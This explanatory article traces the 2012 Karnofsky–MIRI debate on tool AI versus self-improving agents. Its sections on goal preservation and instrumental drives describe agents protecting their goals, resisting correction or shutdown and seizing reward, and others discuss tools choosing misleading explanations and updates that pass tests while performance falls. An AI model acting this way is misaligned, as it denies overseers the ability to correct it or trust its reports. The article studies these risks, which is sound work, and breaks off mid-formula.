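# Self-improving agents or tool AI, and how to choose between them

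## The 2012 dispute and its terms

Tool AI is a proposed kind of advanced artificial intelligence that works out predictions or plans and shows them to people, who then decide what to do. It is usually contrasted with an agent, which chooses actions and carries them out itself. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued publicly over the two ideas with the Singularity Institute, a small research charity concerned with the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute in 2000, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, answered him. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

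The institute wanted advanced AI that reliably has good effects. It used "Friendly AI" to mean both such a system and the research meant to make one possible. Karnofsky understood the institute's plan as building a very powerful agent with a carefully chosen goal, and he argued that a tool might be much safer. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied that a powerful tool has hidden dangers too, that the self-improving agent was one approach among several, and that part of a Friendly AI specialist's job is to work out which approach is safest.

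Both sides were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not exist. Karnofsky used the term to mean a computer far more intelligent than humans in every way that matters. The dispute also had a practical side, since people kept asking GiveWell whether the institute deserved donations.

### How the dispute unfolded

Karnofsky had held his doubts for nearly two years by then, and possibly longer. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He later interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute about its activities (Karnofsky 2011).

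The idea of a tool came up soon afterwards in a conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. The conversation began with a phone call on 10 May 2011, which Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also joined. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate how the world would look after different actions could not simply report the results. Emails followed from 12 May to 24 June, and the two men published an edited record of the conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

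By the end, Tallinn had reduced Karnofsky's position to three claims: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. He thought Karnofsky put the probability that all three were true at 99% or more, while he himself put it below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes. He added that he thought it even more likely that narrower AI systems would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

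The argument reached a wider audience on 11 May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012) posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. In it he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought that even an agent with a thoroughly checked Friendly goal would probably end in disaster, that the institute had neglected the distinction between tools and agents, and that its picture of the future was too specific to be likely. These were his three main objections to the institute's reasoning, and much of the rest of the post concerned the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute authorised them. At the top of the post he printed a comment from Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft. Muehlhauser said that the complaints were either correct or mistaken but not yet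 answered in clear writing, and he put the part about tools in the second group.

The post became Less Wrong's most-upvoted article, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. Paul Crowley, a reader, opened a separate discussion for each objection the day the post appeared. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), commenters argued over whether a tool AI would remain a tool.

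The institute replied in two parts. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), published on 12 June with contributions from Muehlhauser and his colleague Carl Shulman, addressed only the idea of tool AI. On 10 July, Muehlhauser replied point by point to the whole post.

Karnofsky responded in the comments under both. Beneath Yudkowsky's reply he proposed a test case, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. He asked whether a program could compute AIXI's best policy and print it, with no code for carrying it out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's mathematics could not express the kind of purpose Karnofsky had in mind. After another exchange, Karnofsky wrote that they still disagreed about how much one can learn by analogy from existing software, and about how often a good display can make a program's workings understandable.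 He also still did not see why AGI would have to depart so far from ordinary practice that its makers must prove it safe before running it.

They were still talking in January 2014, the date of *A conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. Karnofsky has since moved to Anthropic, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

### The basic terms

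A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a system can rank outcomes. A chess program might give a win 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the standard method is to multiply the number for each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and EU is expected utility. A move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses scores 0.6, so the program chooses it over a move that forces a draw.

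An agent is a system that selects actions by their expected effect on a goal and carries them out, such as a share-trading program that places its own orders. A tool computes and displays options or predictions and leaves every action to a person. Karnofsky's usual example was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it.

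A tool in Karnofsky's sense may well contain a scoring rule, as Google Maps does for routes, but it has no goal that its display serves. Karnofsky said that an observer can fit a utility function to any set of actions, but that no single quantity drives everything Google Maps does, including displaying the results.

An oracle is a system that only answers questions, whether or not it has a goal of answering them. One example is a machine that takes in the drawings of a bridge and says whether the bridge will stand. In the discussions that Karnofsky had seen, an oracle was either a hostile agent that people had locked in a box or an agent with a carefully built desire to be helpful. He insisted that his tool was neither, because it had no desires, yet in his emails to Tallinn he had called it a form of oracle. Yudkowsky also called it an oracle, in full a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle",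 because it only gives answers and those answers are plans. Tallinn also passed on a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

Self-improvement means a system rewrites itself, or builds a successor, so that the result is more capable. For example, a program might discover a faster search method, write it into its own code and run the new version, which may then discover an even faster one.

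Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an AI's goal should be. The AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. For example, if a patient asks for a medicine without knowing she is allergic to it, a system following her extrapolated wishes would give her the one she would have asked for had she known. CEV extends this reasoning to everyone together. Because it specifies what an agent should aim at, it applies to self-improving agents but not to tool AI.

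### Two choices inside one dispute

In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a reader on Less Wrong asked for an explanation that uses neither word. Karnofsky's post contains such an answer, in two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from the existing data, which action would most increase a chosen quantity. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well.

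Suppose a water company has a program for running a reservoir. The program uses the rainfall forecast and the river level to calculate that opening the east gate by a tenth would best reduce the risk of flooding. If the program is a tool, it displays this setting beside the expected water levels and the next-best settings, and an engineer decides what to do. If it is an agent, it makes the same calculation and opens the gate itself. Karnofsky's own example was Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson gave its answers aloud on the show, which he counted as agent mode, but it could as easily have listed its best candidate answers with their scores.

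Neither of the two steps involves self-improvement. Whether a system acts or reports is a separate choice from whether it may alter its own program. Karnofsky had kept these choices apart in 2011, when he described the AI that worried the institute as self-improving, competent in all domains and acting on its own, and wrote to Tallinn as if each were a further condition. Yudkowsky likewise wanted separate estimates of how much risk changes when a system stops modifying itself and when plans pass through a human. But the terms "tool AI" and "self-improving agent" each cover both choices. Combining the choices gives four kinds of system.

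| | Program stays fixed | Program modifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | A factory robot, or a trading program that places its own orders | An AI that rewrites its own code and acts in the world to fulfil CEV (hypothetical) |
| **Reports** | Google Maps displaying a route | A tool that improves itself for a set number of rounds, then stops and only displays answers (hypothetical) |

"Fixed" here means that the program does not change its own methods. Google's engineers can still release a new version.

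The two designs usually compared, Karnofsky's tool and the self-improving agent, are at opposite corners of the table. They differ in two ways, so a difference in safety between them could come from either. The other two corners help to separate these causes. Fixed programs that act were already everywhere in 2012. Yudkowsky's examples were cars that adjust their own fuel mix and computers that reallocate memory without asking anyone. Karnofsky suggested the self-modifying tool, since he did not accept that an AI that improves itself must become an agent.

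Some cases fall between the categories. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* imagined a tool that prints better code for itself and leaves people to install it. The less carefully those people read the code, the closer this seems to self-improvement. A system might also act in the world, but only after a person approves each step. Yudkowsky treated approval as a separate variable that also affects risk. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might be able to take a few harmless actions, such as fetching data from a fixed set of sources.

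### What the parties disagreed about

The two sides disagreed less about safety than the titles of their posts suggest. Karnofsky called tools dangerous, though much less so than agents, and in 2011 he had told Tallinn that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. When a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* credited the institute with the view that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe this, and added later in the thread that he was not completely denying a difference in safety. They disputed how large the difference is and whether it remains once somebody has to write the tool's instructions as mathematics.

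Another question is whether designers are free to choose between a tool and an agent. A safer design helps little if nobody can build a very capable AI that way, or if competition soon pushes its owners into letting it act. Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool by default, because nearly all the software he knew of could run as one. Yudkowsky thought most software does its work without a person's approval. The answer depends partly on engineering and partly on how companies and governments behave, and it could change with the technology.

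The last point of dispute was who is able to judge the designs. Karnofsky had found nothing in the record of the institute's staff to suggest that they were especially suited to the task. Yudkowsky held that comparing designs takes skills that people acquire over years of study, and that these skills are needed even if the best design turns out to be a tool. In the comments after his July reply, Muehlhauser wrote that he understood why people believed that the institute's team existed to build a self-improving agent that would maximise CEV. But he called this "just one approach under consideration", and said that finding the best one required the kind of expertise that the institute hoped to bring together.

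## The case for a self-improving agent with goals fixed in advance

By 2012, writers had been arguing for a self-improving agent for more than a decade. Yudkowsky described an early design in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and proposed a new goal for it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and others added steps to the argument. The combined argument is roughly that an AI that improves itself may become too capable for people to correct. It would then have reason to keep whatever goals it had, so its makers need to get the goals right beforehand. If they do, the agent could stop later, careless projects from building something worse.

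### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for rapid self-improvement in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

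Good's reasoning makes continued improvement plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the process goes. If each rewrite makes a program 10% more capable than before, the program is about 117 times as capable after fifty rewrites as it was at the start. If instead the first rewrite adds 10% of the starting capability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and Good had no measurement of that.

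The institute did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would happen. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said they wanted to make its consequences good and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem. If they were right, a program could make large gains without waiting for new hardware. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else, since he expected improvements to come from many places and spread between competitors. He and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Karnofsky added in 2012 that self-improving algorithms did not seem to have caused many explosions in software so far.

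The case for fixing goals in advance depends on the AI becoming impossible to stop before people have found and corrected the mistakes in its goals. This does not require the most extreme version of the intelligence explosion, though a slower process gives people more chances to find and correct those mistakes.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why a goal-directed system would usually protect its utility function. In his example, an arsonist changes the goal of a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. This would be a terrible outcome by the agent's present goal, so the agent has reason to prevent the change.

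Whether a self-improving agent keeps its goal depends on which goal it uses to evaluate a change. Suppose the agent expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal, and none if it adopts a new goal that awards a million points for an empty room. By its present goal, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and changing it scores 0. But if the agent scored each option by the goal it would have afterwards, the change would win by a million to a thousand. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Designers therefore have to build in goal preservation. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, noted that an agent whose only goal is to maximise its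 reward may simply seize control of the reward. They had in mind a different, future design, whose utility function values states of the world.

Omohundro allowed exceptions. For example, an agent might gain from changing its goal if that made its threats credible. He also argued that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Writers on AI call self-protection and resource acquisition instrumental goals, meaning that an agent pursues them as a means to something else.

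Goal preservation protects a well-chosen goal through every later rewrite, but the same reasoning gives an agent with a mistaken goal grounds to resist correction. This is why the institute thought the work had to come first. However, the argument only covers systems that choose actions by their predicted consequences under a stable goal, and one could doubt that every very capable AI will work this way.

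### Which goals to fix

Muehlhauser and Helm used a "Golem Genie" to illustrate how hard it is to choose a goal. The genie will return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. It has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. If it were told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If it were told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If it were told to satisfy human desires, it might find it easiest to rewire people so that they wanted only to lie on the ground.

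These examples are only intuition pumps, as Muehlhauser and Helm called them. They show that several short, attractive formulas leave out things people care about, but they are less informative about a machine that has learned what people usually mean by such instructions. Such a machine could still lack the goal of doing what people mean, so somebody would have to give it that goal.

CEV is the kind of theory Muehlhauser and Helm recommended, one that defines value by what people would want under better conditions. Under CEV, programmers would give the AI a procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, not a list of values, and the AI would act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do less where the wishes conflict or where it cannot predict them well. He also hoped people would have less reason to fight over who programs it, since the programmers' own values would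 not decide the result.

The plan fixes a procedure in advance, but the procedure's conclusions can change, and Yudkowsky allowed that humanity's extrapolated wishes might replace the procedure itself. But each part of the plan needs mathematics that nobody has supplied. For example, it is unclear how to extrapolate one person's contradictory wishes, or how much agreement is enough.

The plan was attractive because it might have to work only once. A very powerful agent with good goals could stop another group from building a harmful agent a year later, which a harmless AI that answers questions can't do by itself. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that giving an AI the right goals before it outgrew control "may be the only lasting solution for AI risk". This is a large promise, and keeping it would require giving one system enough power to restrain everybody else.

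### Why testing seemed insufficient

Getting the goal right at the start would achieve little if a later rewrite changed it. Yudkowsky raised this problem in a conversation with Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014). He said that each self-modification could fail critically, because an error in the code that controls later modifications can permanently change the system's goal.

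Even a small chance of error matters when a system is rewritten many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal error, the system has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Reducing the chance of error to 1 in a million raises that to about 99.9%. Whoever approves the rewrites therefore needs far more confidence in each one than ordinary software testing gives.

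Yudkowsky trusted statistics when conditions stayed the same. If 1,000 draws from a barrel had all gone well, he would trust the next draw from that barrel. But he thought moving from simulations to the real world, or from ordinary ability to superintelligence, would be like switching to another barrel. He did not expect statistical testing to give even 90% confidence in a superintelligent system.

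The others accepted only part of this. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up, and suggested that more technical work on safety would let people add it later. Amodei asked why a vision system whose internal workings nobody understood should make the whole AI unsafe. Yudkowsky replied that he would basically accept such a component if it only learned about the world and made no decisions. He worried much more about components that chose policies, particularly policies for rewriting the system. Muehlhauser expected a mixture of testing, proof and redundant hardware, as engineers use for a Mars probe, although he thought superintelligence would need far more work.

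### Löb's theorem and the descending chain

The institute's researchers studied an idealised agent that approves a successor only after proving that the successor will be safe. Let T be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It has to be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P when P is a theorem of T, and □P for the sentence "P is provable in T". The logician Martin Löb published this theorem in 1955:

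If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, then T would prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. Therefore a consistent T cannot prove that all its own proofs are correct.

The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. The argument has four steps:

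1. If L is provable, then so is □L → P. The sentence □L is then provable too, and combining the two gives a proof of P. All this reasoning works inside T, so T ⊢ (□L → □P).
2. By assumption, T ⊢ (□P → P). Together with step 1 this gives T ⊢ (□L → P).
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. Since L is provable, T ⊢ □L. With step 2, this gives T ⊢ P.

Now suppose an agent performs an action *b* only after finding a proof in T that *b* is safe, written S(*b*). It considers building a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will do *b* only if □S(*b*) holds. To approve the successor, it must get from □S(*b*) to S(*b*) for every *b*. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent could check a particular proof after the successor had found it, but it cannot approve all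 the successor's future proofs in advance, which building a more capable successor requires.

One way round the problem is to give the successor weaker axioms. Start with a system T0 for ordinary arithmetic. Form T1 by adding axioms which state that whatever T0 proves is true, then form T2 by adding the same kind of axioms about T1, and so on up to T10. An agent that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, because T10 includes the assumption that proofs in T9 are correct. The successor can approve one that uses T8 by the same reasoning:

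T10 → T9 → T8 → T7 → T6 → T5 → T4 → T3 → T2 → T1 → T0

The tenth rewrite produces an agent at T0, which may be faster than its predecessors but has no lower level to move to, so it cannot approve a successor by this method. An agent that starts at level 1,000 also runs out of levels, only later. Mathematicians can define infinite levels too, but any descending sequence from one of them still ends after finitely many steps.

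The mathematician Nik Weaver discussed the same difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He pointed out that a machine in this position cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite is sound. He also found the problem much easier when the successor is allowed to think but not act, or when the machine may rewrite only certain parts of its code. This gives some support to Karnofsky's side, since a successor that only reports is closer to a tool.

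### What the research solved and left open

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if agents that have it preserve it whenever they modify themselves. Abram Demski, who has worked on the problem for years, describes it more broadly in *Seeking Collaborators* as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

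Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial constructions in which the axioms need not get weaker at each step, but avoiding that weakening can cause a different failure. Suppose an agent must press a button, but can do so on any day. On Monday it reasons that it can wait, because Tuesday's version will make sure the button gets pressed. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday. Every version approves the next, and none ever presses the button. Demski and Scott Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this "procrastination paradox" happens to agents that trust their future selves without reason. They add that results up to then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough.

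Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own beliefs in this way. It proposes two consistent replacements. Building an agent that improves itself safely would still take much more than a consistent logic.

An agent could instead use probabilities, approving a successor because it expects good results, without proving that every action will be safe. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason this way, but he did not show that their properties would carry over to their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They studied versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows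 the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

These results still assume a lot about what the agent knows. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned technical note, examines an agent that makes errors in predicting its future best choice. The errors carry over into the final guarantee without growing, but the guarantee becomes exact only if learning eventually removes them, and the note does not prove that it will. Demski has since turned to models closer to the work of AI companies. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he represents human scientific progress as one learning process and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

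AI developers have mostly taken a more practical approach. By 2026, agents were proposing changes to their own code and instructions, and automated tests or reviewers decided whether to accept them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. The limit also holds for checks that use randomness, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

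This result is less damaging than it first appears, because a cautious project could reject every doubtful change and accept slower progress. Moser and colleagues also showed that the guarantees hold again if the check has a time limit, a finite list of proposals and a score based only on what it can observe within that limit. In their more worrying example, the observed score rises with every update in a series while true performance falls. A project that relied on tests alone could therefore approve every update and end up with a worse system.

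### Would a carefully checked theory still fail?

Karnofsky's first objection went beyond self-modification. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument for its AI's goal, which it believed was airtight and which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. Even then, he put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

Karnofsky began from a comment by Wei Dai, a computer scientist, about cryptography. Cryptographers have offered proofs that a system was secure and later found that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky thought an AI project faced further risks. The goal might match what its programmers intended and still be catastrophic. The AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that appears only after the AI has changed its surroundings. And the project would be making what he called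 "the world's largest bet" on a theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

The 90% figure is hard to assess, and he admitted he had no tight argument for it. Suppose success requires a correct proof, the right definition of safety, good values and a sound model of the world. If these are independent and equally likely, overall success falls below 10% only when each has less than about a 56% chance. That seems pessimistic for a proof that 100 experts have checked. It seems less pessimistic for the choice of values, where an expert can verify every line and still share the authors' mistake. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since one misunderstanding could spoil several parts at once.

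Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that human values are complicated but finite. He wrote that the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and that people want only so many things. He did not see how Karnofsky could know in advance that every sane and careful group would miss something fatal. He also rejected the idea that proof alone would make an AI safe. He thought that proving a goal survives self-modification gives the project a chance, but that most plausible-sounding goals that pass this test would still kill everyone, so safety comes mostly from "proving the right thing". CEV was also meant to include ways for the AI to detect errors in its own goal.

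This seems a fair answer to the claim that success is beyond human ability, but it does not show that success is likely. A finite problem can still be too large for the time available. A commenter on the reply mentioned that somebody had recently combined 14 bugs to break into the Chrome browser, which does not modify itself. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong, but neither condition held for the project Karnofsky described.

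### What its advocates came to prefer

Yudkowsky later stopped recommending CEV for the first powerful AI. On Arbital, a website where he explained AI alignment in the mid-2010s, he argued that the first one should probably be a "task-directed" AGI. People would give it orders of limited scope, and it would carry them out with few side effects and then stop. Its makers would have to specify the task and the acceptable side effects, but not everything that humanity values. CEV might be a suitable goal for a later AI.

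Yudkowsky still wanted the first AI to do something important enough to prevent careless projects from causing a catastrophe. But he no longer assumed that it would have to rewrite itself extensively. Arbital also discussed designs that use algorithms people understand and rarely modify themselves. Such an AI would be an agent, but its program would be mostly fixed, like that of Karnofsky's tool.

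By 2022 he was pessimistic about this plan as well. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he wrote that CEV was far too complex for a first attempt. The alternative was a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. He thought this was also very hard to build, because an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being stopped.

MIRI changed its strategy accordingly. In January 2024 it announced that it was giving policy and public communication priority over technical research, which it thought was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that solving the technical problem would take much longer than the companies now building AI are likely to wait,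 though they do not claim that it is unsolvable.

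## The case for tool AI

The arguments for fixing an AI's goals in advance apply only to an AI that has goals. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI need not have any. He noticed that Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an AI as a system that tries to achieve goals by acting in the world, so it assumes what he wanted someone to argue for. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he starts from the software people already use, nearly all of which can display its results without acting on them.

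### Scoring without acting

Karnofsky's instructions for a tool and for an agent begin with the same calculation and differ only in the second step. If programmers can find where the first step ends in the code, they can write the second to make the program either a tool or an agent. It seemed to Karnofsky, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before taking any.

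A tool still searches for the highest-scoring option, but only within its own calculation. Google Maps doesn't score what the driver does next, so misleading the driver wouldn't raise any score. Karnofsky called it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He expected mistakes, since the program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect deception, and people are much more likely to notice a mistake that isn't being hidden.

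This reasoning holds as long as the display follows fixed rules. A program that chose its explanations by their effect on the reader could favor misleading ones, a possibility central to Yudkowsky's objections.

The closest thing to an earlier reply that Karnofsky could find was Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. It argues that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, because it has to decide how to think and what knowledge to acquire. Karnofsky found this vague. Existing programs already ran powerful searches as tools, and the essay did not explain why more powerful programs could not.

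He also asked which routes to AGI would let programmers design a utility function by hand but would not let them make the system display its chosen action instead of taking it. Some routes, such as copying and enhancing a human brain that nobody understands, might rule out a tool, but most of these would also rule out a hand-designed Friendly goal. This is a strong argument against the institute's plan as he understood it, though it doesn't show that either design is possible. A system that goes straight from observations to actions may contain no list of scored options, in which case its owners could display the action it selects but not the reasons for it.

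### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital manager asks a program how to cut waiting times. The program estimates how much each plan would shorten the average wait of the patients on the list, and gives each plan a score between 0 and 1.

| Plan | Score | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new patients for three months | 0.9 | Fewer people join the list |
| Open evening clinics | 0.7 | Doctors see more people each week |
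| Send appointment reminders | 0.4 | Fewer people miss their appointments |

An agent selects the plan that scores 0.9 and changes the booking system, so the hospital starts turning sick people away. A tool shows the table to the manager, who sees how the top plan works, rejects it and opens evening clinics instead. She can also correct the question by asking the program to count everyone who seeks an appointment, including the people the hospital refuses. The top plan's score might then fall to 0.1.

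Both programs make the same calculation with the same flaw. The tool is safer here because a person sees how the plan works before anything happens. If the screen showed only "referral management, 0.9", the manager might well approve the plan. Karnofsky therefore wanted the display to include a plan's likely intermediate effects as well as its score.

*Tools versus agents*, a Less Wrong post about his critique, uses a more extreme example. An AI asked to prevent human suffering proposes two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. No sane user would approve the first. The hospital's problem is more typical of what a user would have to catch, because the harmful plan there does achieve what she asked for.

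### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published two sketches of a tool in code. The earlier one, from 13 May, has only two lines. It takes some data and one hypothetical action, predicts what would follow, and prints the prediction. On 18 May Karnofsky wrote a longer version that also searches for the best action. With the punctuation simplified, it works like this:

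1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`: the program reads the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule. The manager's request becomes a rule that gives shorter waits higher scores.
2. `foreach action in all_possible_actions`: the program goes through a fixed list of actions and applies the next three lines to each.
3. `action_outcome = prediction_function(action, data)`: it predicts what would happen if someone took the action, using a fixed set of data.
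4. `utility = utility_function(action_outcome)`: it scores the predicted outcome.
5. `if (utility > leading_utility)`: if this score beats the best so far, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it.
6. `report(leading_action)`: when the list is finished, the program displays the winner. Karnofsky imagined an interface like that of Google Maps, which would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and conditions.

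Replacing `report` with `execute` in the last line would turn this tool into an agent. The separation is therefore very clear, but anyone who has the code can undo it. Tallinn pointed out that a simple master program could repeatedly query the predictor and act on the results. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true.

The code also stores only the leading action. To show the manager the plans that scored 0.7 and 0.4, as his 2012 description requires, it would have to keep the others too. This is easy with three plans, but with billions somebody has to decide which ones are worth showing.

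Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do something that people and computers could not do in 2011. He expected researchers to work out how humans predict things, then run the same method on better hardware with more data. This function worried Tallinn, who had already warned that a system might take over more computing resources to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky replied that any system that compares actions must, like people, be able to estimate their consequences without performing them. He considered the function a formula that turned data into a prediction, and he did not see how calculating it could interfere with the world.

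This argument is convincing if people understand the formula. But developers have since trained prediction systems on large amounts of data without first discovering how humans predict, so they can't assume they know what happens inside those systems. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that the code contains names for several very hard abilities but no explanation of how they would work.

### Using a tool to design an agent

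Karnofsky also wanted a tool because people could experiment with it. They could change an assumption, run the program again and see which predictions changed. They could also test a goal before giving it to an agent. If the hospital planned to build an agent that minimised waiting times, the designers could first run a tool with the same scoring rule. The tool would display the plan to refuse new patients, and the designers could change the rule before building the agent.

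He thought a general tool might help so much with Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work on the theory unnecessary. However, a test like this reveals only the plans the tool finds, and a more capable agent with the same goal might find a harmful plan that the tool missed.

Some researchers still think tool AI could provide most of the benefits of AI. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that controllable tool AI could do much of what people hope superintelligence will do, such as curing cancer.

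### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

Karnofsky expected three objections. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a self-modifying program could still be a tool if it stopped after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence. He had described such a loop to Tallinn in 2011. The program modifies its prediction function and calculates a plan. If the plan is good enough, the program displays it and stops. Otherwise, it repeats the process.

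In this loop only the prediction function changes, so the code that displays the answer stays as people wrote it. That is an advantage over a program that may rewrite every part of itself. But people would still need to check the new prediction function, which could be much harder to understand than the original.

Karnofsky also doubted that self-improvement would come before useful tools. To recognise a better design for general intelligence, a program would need to understand general intelligence well, and by then it would probably be a very useful tool. A program could learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate the whole game, but he did not think anyone could simulate the whole world. Tallinn thought it would be easier to build a superintelligent program by using its early versions to develop later ones. Karnofsky expected developers to ask an early system for suggestions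 and consider them before making any changes.

The next objection was that a program needs data to score its options, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky's tool works with the data it already has. If more would help, it shows what is missing and how people could get it. The hospital's program might show that its estimate for evening clinics depends on how many nurses would work late, and suggest a survey. The manager decides whether to send one. After many such proposals had turned out well, she could let the program send routine surveys without asking her. Karnofsky wanted autonomy to grow this way, one kind of task at a time.

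This seems a good answer for surveys. But a long record of harmless requests is weaker evidence about a new kind of request, so somebody has to notice when one appears.

The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act before thoroughly checking it. He added that such a person would not slow down to use Friendliness theory either. He concluded that the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

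His argument is strongest when the programmer knows the launch is reckless. A team that wrongly believed its agent was safe might have used better theory if it had been available and easy to apply. His security measures would also have to cover many people because, as one commenter pointed out, anyone with the technology for a general tool would also have the technology for an agent, and demand for agents would be as strong as ever.

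### AIXI as a tool

Karnofsky chose AIXI as his test case under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* because its mathematics is exact, and he did not claim that it was a promising way to build AI. AIXI compares policies, and a policy specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. The best policy *p* is the one with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

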